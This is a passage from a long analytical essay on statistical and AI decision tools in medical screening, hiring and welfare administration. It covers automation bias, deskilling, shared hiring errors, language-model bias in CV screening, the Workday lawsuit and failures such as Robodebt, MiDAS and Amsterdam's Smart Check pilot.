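The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. For every 1,000 women, the software group had about 1.4 more cancers detected at screening but only about 0.2 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise probably not have been found within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding those early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and those women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

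MASAI can't show complementarity either, because no group of mammograms went to the software alone. But the people running a screening programme need to know whether the new arrangement is at least as good as their present one. On the evidence so far it is, and it gives radiologists far less work. The trial is also unusual because it tested a whole way of working on real patients and followed them for up to two years.

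*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. It saves less work than the MASAI arrangement, but a mistake by the software cannot influence the first two readings.

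### When the advice is wrong

Doctors risk automation bias whenever they see a model's answer before settling on their own. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the software's suggestions were wrong. In a later trial, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI's strengths and weaknesses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. In the research that paper reviews, trainees and non-specialists were the most likely to agree with a model's wrong answer.

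Similar errors have affected patients. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in about a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

Experiments on wrong advice often include far more of it than a doctor would meet in practice, so their results don't show the overall effect of using a model. That effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If doctors are right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time when the model's advice is correct, and 40% of the time when it is wrong, using the model improves their overall accuracy only if its advice is correct more than 70% of the time.

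| Model's accuracy | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 70% | The model makes doctors worse |
| 75% | 75% | 77.5% | The pair beats both |
| 90% | 75% | 85% | Doctors improve but do worse than the model |

With these numbers, a doctor using the model does better than either alone only if the model's accuracy is between 70% and 80%. Below that range, the doctor would do better alone, because the model's bad advice hurts more than its good advice helps. Above it, doctors reject too many correct answers to beat the model. This may partly explain why pairs fell short in Vaccaro's collection when the AI was better than the human. To widen the range, doctors would have to get better at telling good advice from bad. Using a more accurate model does not give them this skill, and may make it harder to learn because they will see fewer mistakes.

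### Whether doctors lose their skill

Doctors may also get worse at working without a model. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%.

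A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI software before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients with an adenoma found fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the software caused the drop, doctors who had come to depend on it were missing adenomas in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without it.

But the patients examined without the software in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution for such reasons, and Sánchez considers the study too weak to show how large or lasting any loss of skill is. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software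 later did better colonoscopies. Their study covered only six doctors and used old records, so it is no more conclusive than the other. The software may teach beginners what to look for and let experienced doctors become less watchful, but nobody has established this.

If the trials and Budzyń's study are both right, a clinic whose software always works would still find more adenomas than before. The loss of skill would matter when the system failed or when a doctor moved to a hospital without it. However, the gain is less certain in ordinary practice than in trials, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday use have questioned it.

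A clinic could check how well its doctors perform without the software by having them do a small, random share of colonoscopies without it each year. If the software helps, those patients would get a slightly worse examination. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known findings would avoid that problem, but it would test only whether they notice a growth on the screen, not whether they steer the camera to where it can be seen.

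## Hiring by score, and the cost of one tool used by many employers

An applicant rejected by one employer can apply to others, just as a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor. The harm from a wrong rejection therefore depends partly on how likely the next employer is to make the same mistake. This matters because employers have good reason to use simple scores.

### Formulas and judgment on the same applicants

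*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared a formula with assessors' overall opinions, which the paper calls holistic judgment. Both used the same test scores, interview ratings and exercises, and the assessors also knew the jobs and organisations. The formula was sometimes a simple average of the scores. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and later outcomes.

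| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 | 3 |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 jobs, and half of them would do the work well. Hiring by lottery would yield 150 good workers. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, holistic judgment that correlates 0.28 with performance would yield about 189, and a formula that correlates 0.44 would yield about 213. That is 24 more than judgment, though 87 of the people hired by formula would still do the work poorly. The formula adds about 63 good workers over the lottery and judgment adds about 39, so using judgment instead of the formula loses more than a third of the gain in this example. Kuncel and colleagues estimate the loss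 at about a quarter.

The formula's lead on job performance seems secure, though its size is less certain. With the strictest correction for weights that fit one sample too closely, the formula's correlation falls to 0.40 for job performance and to 0.36 for promotion, where it only ties the assessors. The nine samples contain fewer than 1,400 people. For one sample, the researchers had to compare two separate reviews, so the assessors may not have had the same information as the formula. Performance often meant a supervisor's rating, so a formula that predicts it well may also be predicting whom supervisors like.

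A small firm can use this result without its own data. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or from the average of several experts' opinions, which fits Dawes's finding that rough weights are enough. Kuncel and colleagues would still have experts conduct the interviews and rate the answers.

But managers may not follow the score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant. In an early draft, they estimated that the test increased the time new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

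The draft concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased, not because they were better informed. The researchers later claimed only that managers sometimes know something useful, but also make exceptions out of bias or error. A manager might reasonably choose someone who will leave sooner but works faster. The researchers checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. Length of stay is a sensible target where constant turnover is expensive, but it would be a poor one for a research laboratory, which may gain more from two years of a brilliant scientist than from ten years of an average one.

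### What a firm's past hires leave out

Everyone who takes a job test answers the same questions, but models that screen CVs usually learn from a firm's past decisions. Like bail decisions, those decisions leave some outcomes unrecorded. The firm knows how applicants performed in interviews only if it interviewed them, and how well they did the job only if it hired them.

Recruiters may reject people for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study in which recruiters of software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV, and another in which recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies. Amazon built a screening model that marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

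How such bias enters a model depends on what the model predicts. Suppose recruiters have demanded more of women than of men. A model that predicts whom recruiters will choose would do the same. One that predicts how well hired people perform might instead demand less of women than of men, because the women who met the higher standard would be better on average than the men. But that model would have no performance data for the women recruiters turned away, so it could not show how many of them would have done well.

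Li and colleagues tested a way to fill this gap, using past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built two models, both of which predicted whether the firm would end up hiring an applicant if it held an interview. The standard model selected the people with the highest predicted chance. The exploring model ranked people by the top of a plausible range:

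score = predicted chance + allowance for uncertainty

A firm might have interviewed 1,000 applicants of one kind and only 20 of another, and hired 20% of each group. If the exploring model adds one standard error to each rate as an allowance for uncertainty, the first group scores 21% and the second 29%, so the model selects applicants from the second group first. As the firm interviews more of them, the allowance shrinks, and the model keeps favoring them only if they do well.

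| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models beat the recruiters easily, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Even without data on race, ethnicity and gender, the exploring model selected a more diverse group than the recruiters did. An employer that measured only the hiring rate would choose the standard model and lose the chance to learn about the people that model rejects.

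The hiring rates in the table assume that applicants without interviews would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This is more believable here than in bail cases, because recruiters had little information besides the CV. Because the firm assigned CVs to screeners at random, the researchers could also compare strict screeners with lenient ones, as other studies have done with judges. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were not spotting hidden talent.

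One weakness of the study is that its models predict whether an applicant would be hired, which reflects the opinions of the firm's interviewers and any biases they have. The study had later job ratings and promotions for a small number of workers, and both models' scores seemed to match these better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. The study was also a simulation at one firm. The models could learn only from applicants whom the real recruiters had interviewed, so the exploring model's most unusual choices were never tested.

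### When AI conducts the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a different use of AI in a real hiring process. A recruitment firm used an AI voice agent to interview applicants, while human recruiters assessed the interviews and a standardised test and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025).

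The firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interview, a human interview or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 assigned directly to AI or to a human, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. Per applicant, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse than human interviewers.

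The 17% is measured across everyone who applied, and starts rose by 18%, so the share of starters who stayed was about the same in both groups. The firm got more workers from the same applicants, which is valuable when it has many posts to fill. Thirty days is too short to show whether the new workers were better at the job.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's notes. Yet nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

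Meehl's followers recommend that people collect the facts and a formula combine them. This experiment reversed those roles, so it is good evidence that AI can collect useful information about applicants, but it provides no evidence that a model should score them.

### When every employer makes the same mistake

The sixth premise is that the errors a model still makes are distributed no more harmfully than the experts' errors were. In hiring, this can be false even if the model makes fewer errors than the recruiters it replaces.

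Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one tool that makes the same error everywhere, the chance is 30%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records. Noise in recruiters' judgments makes each recruiter less accurate, but it also means that an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer may be accepted by another.

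Better accuracy does not remove this problem. If all ten employers used the same tool and it wrongly rejected only 1% of qualified people, 10,000 in every million would be rejected by all ten, compared with six if careless recruiters made the decisions independently.

However, real recruiters don't judge applicants independently, because they share many prejudices. Suppose one qualified applicant in ten has an accent, an employment gap or some other feature that makes each employer 90% likely to reject them. The other nine face a 23% chance of rejection at each employer, so the average is still 30%.

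| How errors relate across employers | Wrongly rejected by each employer | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300,000 in a million | 6 in a million |
| One group faces shared prejudice | 300,000 in a million | about 35,000 in a million |
| One tool, same errors everywhere | 300,000 in a million | 300,000 in a million |

If recruiters share even a modest amount of prejudice, the figure that assumes they decide independently is thousands of times too low. Comparing a shared tool with independent recruiters is therefore unfair, as defenders of screening tools say. But in this example the shared tool still excludes more than eight times as many people as the prejudiced recruiters do.

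A large experiment gives some idea of how far employers share the same biases. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for about half of the lost replies. A Black applicant would therefore meet bias at many companies, but would do much better at some than at others. This variation would shrink if all the companies adopted one biased tool, though a shared tool that was fair would improve the worst companies.

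The harm is also limited by the number of jobs. If employers have to fill their posts, a tool that shuts out one qualified person usually lets in another, and the total number of people in work may not change. Peng and Garg (2024) modelled this competition for jobs in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. A shared tool selected weaker applicants under ordinary kinds of error, but more of the successful ones got their first-choice job, because an applicant who scored well with one employer scored well with all of them and could choose among them. A shared tool also gave less of an advantage to people who sent out many applications. The remaining objection is that a shared tool can concentrate errors on the same people. A person who misses ten jobs may be out of work for a year, even though ten people who each missed one could all find another.

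Employers can also lose from sharing a tool, as Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). This example applies their reasoning to invented numbers. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad, and chance decides which firm picks first. A recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. A tool does better, with 2%, 32% and 66%. The table shows how often a firm hires the bad applicant.

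| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own recruiter | The other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| The tool | 9.1% | 17.0% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each hires the bad applicant 17.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% if both keep their recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that picks second. The first firm has already hired the top name on the list, so the second firm takes the next name, which is the bad applicant 32% of the time. A recruiter who assessed the two remaining applicants afresh would choose the bad one only 25% of the time.

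The loss in this example is small, and a better tool would remove it. If the tool ranked the bad applicant last 70% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. So the theory shows that a more accurate tool can make hiring worse overall, but not that any particular tool does.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary hiring wrongs applicants when the same rule shuts them out of a large part of the job market, because nobody has a good enough reason for so great a harm. In their view, a single employer that rejects applicants arbitrarily, for example because it dislikes their typeface, does not necessarily wrong them. They suggest adding some randomness to hiring decisions made with a shared rule. An employer could interview a small random share of the people its tool rejects, which would give those applicants a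 chance and supply some of the missing outcome data that Li and colleagues' exploring model is designed to collect.

### How far models share errors

How much this matters depends on how similar the tools are. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Creel and their colleagues compared how often all the models in a group fail the same person with how often they would if their errors were independent. They found that training models on the same data reliably made shared failures more common.

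Connor Toups and colleagues applied this approach to commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). All the available systems failed on some of the same inputs, so switching vendors would not have helped the users who supplied them. Improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of these shared failures.

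Language models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model may be more likely to be wrongly rejected by others.

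Most of this evidence comes from test questions and labelled datasets, where researchers know the right answer. In real hiring, repeated rejections may mean that a shared tool has made the same error many times, or that the applicant is unsuited to the work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many employers' decisions about the same people and independent evidence of how well those people can do the job.

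### Bias in language models that read CVs

A language model can screen CVs without being trained on an employer's past hires, which avoids one source of bias but brings in others from its general training. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly varied names and qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by about one to three percentage points.

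Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid discrimination worked in simple tests but often failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company description and an order to accept only the best applicants. The models then favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

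These results conflict on race, so an employer can't assume that a model will favour or disfavour a particular group. The bias depends on the model and on the wording around the CV. Developers have replaced the models in the first study, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones. An employer would have to test the exact model and instructions it plans to use, and repeat the test after each update.

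Another bias has no counterpart among recruiters. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves to equally good ones written by people or other models. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. If most employers used one company's model, applicants would have a strong reason to use it too.

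Recruiters who check a model's recommendations may not correct its biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and her colleagues ran an online experiment in which 528 people chose applicants to interview, with or without simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed the advice up to 90% of the time. The participants had no job to fill, so experienced recruiters might resist more. But recruiters who spend half a minute on a CV have little time to notice a pattern that appears only across many applicants.

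### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that companies use to manage job applications, may show how American law treats a tool that many employers share. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 and says that companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools consider only qualifications.

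Workday does not employ the applicants, so the plaintiffs first had to show that discrimination law could apply to it. In January 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let Mobley try again. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains the theory that succeeded that July. If employers give Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview, Workday may be acting as their agent, and an agent can be liable. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the court distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, which employers do not entrust with that task. The court assumed that Mobley's account was true, as is standard at this stage, so he still has to prove it.

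In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for allowing this low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge also let most of the claims under California law proceed. Many plaintiffs live elsewhere, but lawyers at Duane Morris explain that these claims could go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools in California. In September the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent much larger groups, which could include millions of applicants.

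Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which concern whether the employers really share one tool. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. The plaintiffs reply that the features apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether they discriminate.

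The risk of shared errors also depends on how much each employer's settings change the results. If the settings make little difference, the software may wrongly reject the same applicant at one company after another, but if they change the results substantially, an applicant rejected at one company has a real chance at the next.

Workday also argues that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that turned on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare how often equally qualified older and younger applicants succeeded before and after an employer turned a feature on. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, because the case data do not include it, and gave no opinion on whether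 the tools caused the rejections.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, but each would first have to find out whether the software had scored them.

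## Automated decisions in public agencies and their failures

Unlike a job applicant, a person who needs unemployment benefit can apply to only one agency. That agency can also demand money back, add a penalty, and take both from the person's wages or tax refund. The seventh premise, that the people affected can still get reasons, have mistakes corrected and hold someone responsible, therefore matters a great deal when the agency's computer is wrong.

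The first premise also needs checking, because an agency may use a rule that nobody has compared with outcomes. Researchers had tested every rule in Grove's meta-analysis, however simple, against what later happened to people. A formula that officials write and use without testing is also a mechanical rule, but the research on formulas and experts is not evidence that it is accurate.

### How Robodebt created debts

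Australia's Robodebt scheme used an untested formula of this kind. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (later Services Australia) used it to look for people who had received too much income support because they had under-reported their wages. By law, the payment for each fortnight depended on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department used those totals:

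1. It took the person's wages for the year from tax records.
2. It divided them evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported, and invited them to prove otherwise.
5. If they did not, it demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $100 a fortnight. Her wages for the year come to $19,500, which the formula spreads evenly at $750 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

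| | What happened | What the formula assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $2,275 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,225 |

She would have to pay $4,647.50, including the 10% penalty that the department added to such debts, although she had reported her wages correctly and owed nothing. Students were especially likely to have uneven incomes like hers because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

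She could clear the debt by proving what she had earned each fortnight, but such proof was often hard to get. A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the Commission's overview. The department asked about wages from as long as five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

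Deanna Amato, a local government employee, first heard of her $2,754 debt when the department took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an old address, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*. When she didn't reply, it averaged her income over three months in 2011–12. InnovationAus' *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* reports that the department recalculated the overpayment as $1.48 after she took legal action.

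Before Robodebt, staff compared tax records with reported wages to pick out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, then contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any such inquiry. The department planned to review 866,857 cases from three financial years, about 14 times as many as staff would have checked in three years at the earlier rate.

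The department could have tested the averaging formula on those earlier checks. Staff had probably obtained the real dates and amounts of pay for many of the files, so it could have counted how often the formula gave the wrong debt. It did run a pilot in 2015, in which only about 40% of people made contact. From this, the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of reviews at full scale could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. By January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version, had debts based on averaging.

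Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme. According to the Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*, the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

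### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide whether people had committed fraud. The agency was short of funds after the 2008 recession and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 its new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began issuing fraud findings, some on claims dating back to 2007. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked these findings and that the system had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

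When the state reviewed the fraud findings that no person had checked, 93% were wrong. That figure covers only part of the agency's fraud findings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency made about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them, or at least 40%, were false, and it was still reviewing others.

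The penalties could be much larger than the benefits in dispute. According to Bridge Michigan, by early 2017 the agency had taken more than $14,000 from the pay of Jason Doss, a worker near Detroit, and said he still owed nearly $70,000, of which more than $62,000 was a penalty. People who had sued the state in 2015 agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave it final approval 15 months later.

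### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Even a carefully tested model can produce mostly false accusations if an agency treats every claim it flags as proven fraud, because few claims are fraudulent. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones.

- It flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims.
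- It flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones.
- Of the 5,750 flagged claims, only 14% are fraudulent.

The test is right about nearly 95% of all claims, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same problem with using accuracy to judge predictions of reoffending.

The same test looks much better where fraud is more common:

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
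|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,750 | 14% |
| 3% | 7,250 | 33% |
| 50% | 42,500 | 94% |

An agency could test a model on old case files, half of them fraudulent, and conclude that its flags are nearly always right. If only 1% of claims are fraudulent when the model is in use, nearly all its flags would be false alarms. For half the flags to be right at that rate, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of honest claims.

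The test is still useful. An investigator would find fraud in 14 of every 100 flagged claims, compared with one of every 100 picked at random. The harm comes when an agency acts on a flag without investigating. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of honest claims instead of 5%, 93% of its flags would be wrong, the same share as in Michigan's review. This doesn't show how MiDAS went wrong, but a system whose flags are wrong that often can still be of some use for deciding which files to open.

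An agency also needs to know how common fraud is. Its own investigations can give a misleading estimate because they mostly cover people it already suspected, which is the selective-labels problem again. Checking a small random sample of claims would give a better estimate and show what kinds of fraud the model misses.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

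The score contributed to the harm by affecting which families officials investigated. The amount a family had to repay depended on the law's recovery rules, under which a small mistake or a missing document could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Officials also failed to correct wrong accusations.

Suppose a family receives €10,000 in a year and can't account for €300 of it. The law determines whether the family must repay €300 or the full €10,000, regardless of whether officials chose its file at random or because of a biased score. A fairer score would therefore have spread the investigations more evenly without reducing the debts. Migrant families would still have faced more investigations under a milder law, though the debts would have been smaller.

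Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that an algorithm played "a leading role" in the affair. That is plausible as an account of how people came under suspicion. It is less convincing as an explanation of why suspicion ruined them, because a year's benefit could be reclaimed only if officials and the law allowed it.

### Amsterdam's careful attempt

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already decided which welfare applications to send for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

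Smart Check was a statistical rule trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on the system, the city also planned for one person to check whether each flagged application was worth investigating, a second to investigate it, and a third to make the decision.

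The city also consulted the people the model would score. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some of the facts it had planned to use, but still opposed the project. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it for bias. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. By another measure, Dutch citizens fared worse, because 39.6% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3% of the flags on non-citizens. The city corrected the first difference by changing how much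 weight the model gave to past cases from each group, which widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| Who chose the cases | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
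| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the 2023 pilot, the corrected model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Earlier tests had suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more people than they did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. One likely reason, as in the fraud example, is that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excessive flagging by raising the threshold.

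The Pulitzer Center says that a person was to review each application in the pilot alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it had, the city could compare the model's results only with caseworkers' screening of earlier applications, which is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same applications.

The new bias is also uncertain. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size if the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten and half the applicants were women.

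Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The city's decision to stop using the model was reasonable, since the model led to more investigations but was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Bias was a weaker reason for going back to caseworkers, because the city's test had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

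### Officials without a model

Anyone who wants to leave these decisions to officials has to account for results like Amsterdam's. Officials can also be inconsistent, like the judges who recommended very different sentences for the same hypothetical crime. Benefits applicants usually see only one official's decision, so they can't tell whether another would have decided differently.

Careful human checking can be intrusive as well. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She challenged the decision in court and won.

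Her case shows what a person can do when she knows the accusation and can dispute it in court, but not whether officials or models decide more accurately. Robodebt and MiDAS made it much harder for people to learn what they were accused of and dispute it, and they did this to far more people at once than a suspicious neighbour could.

### What people needed to challenge a decision

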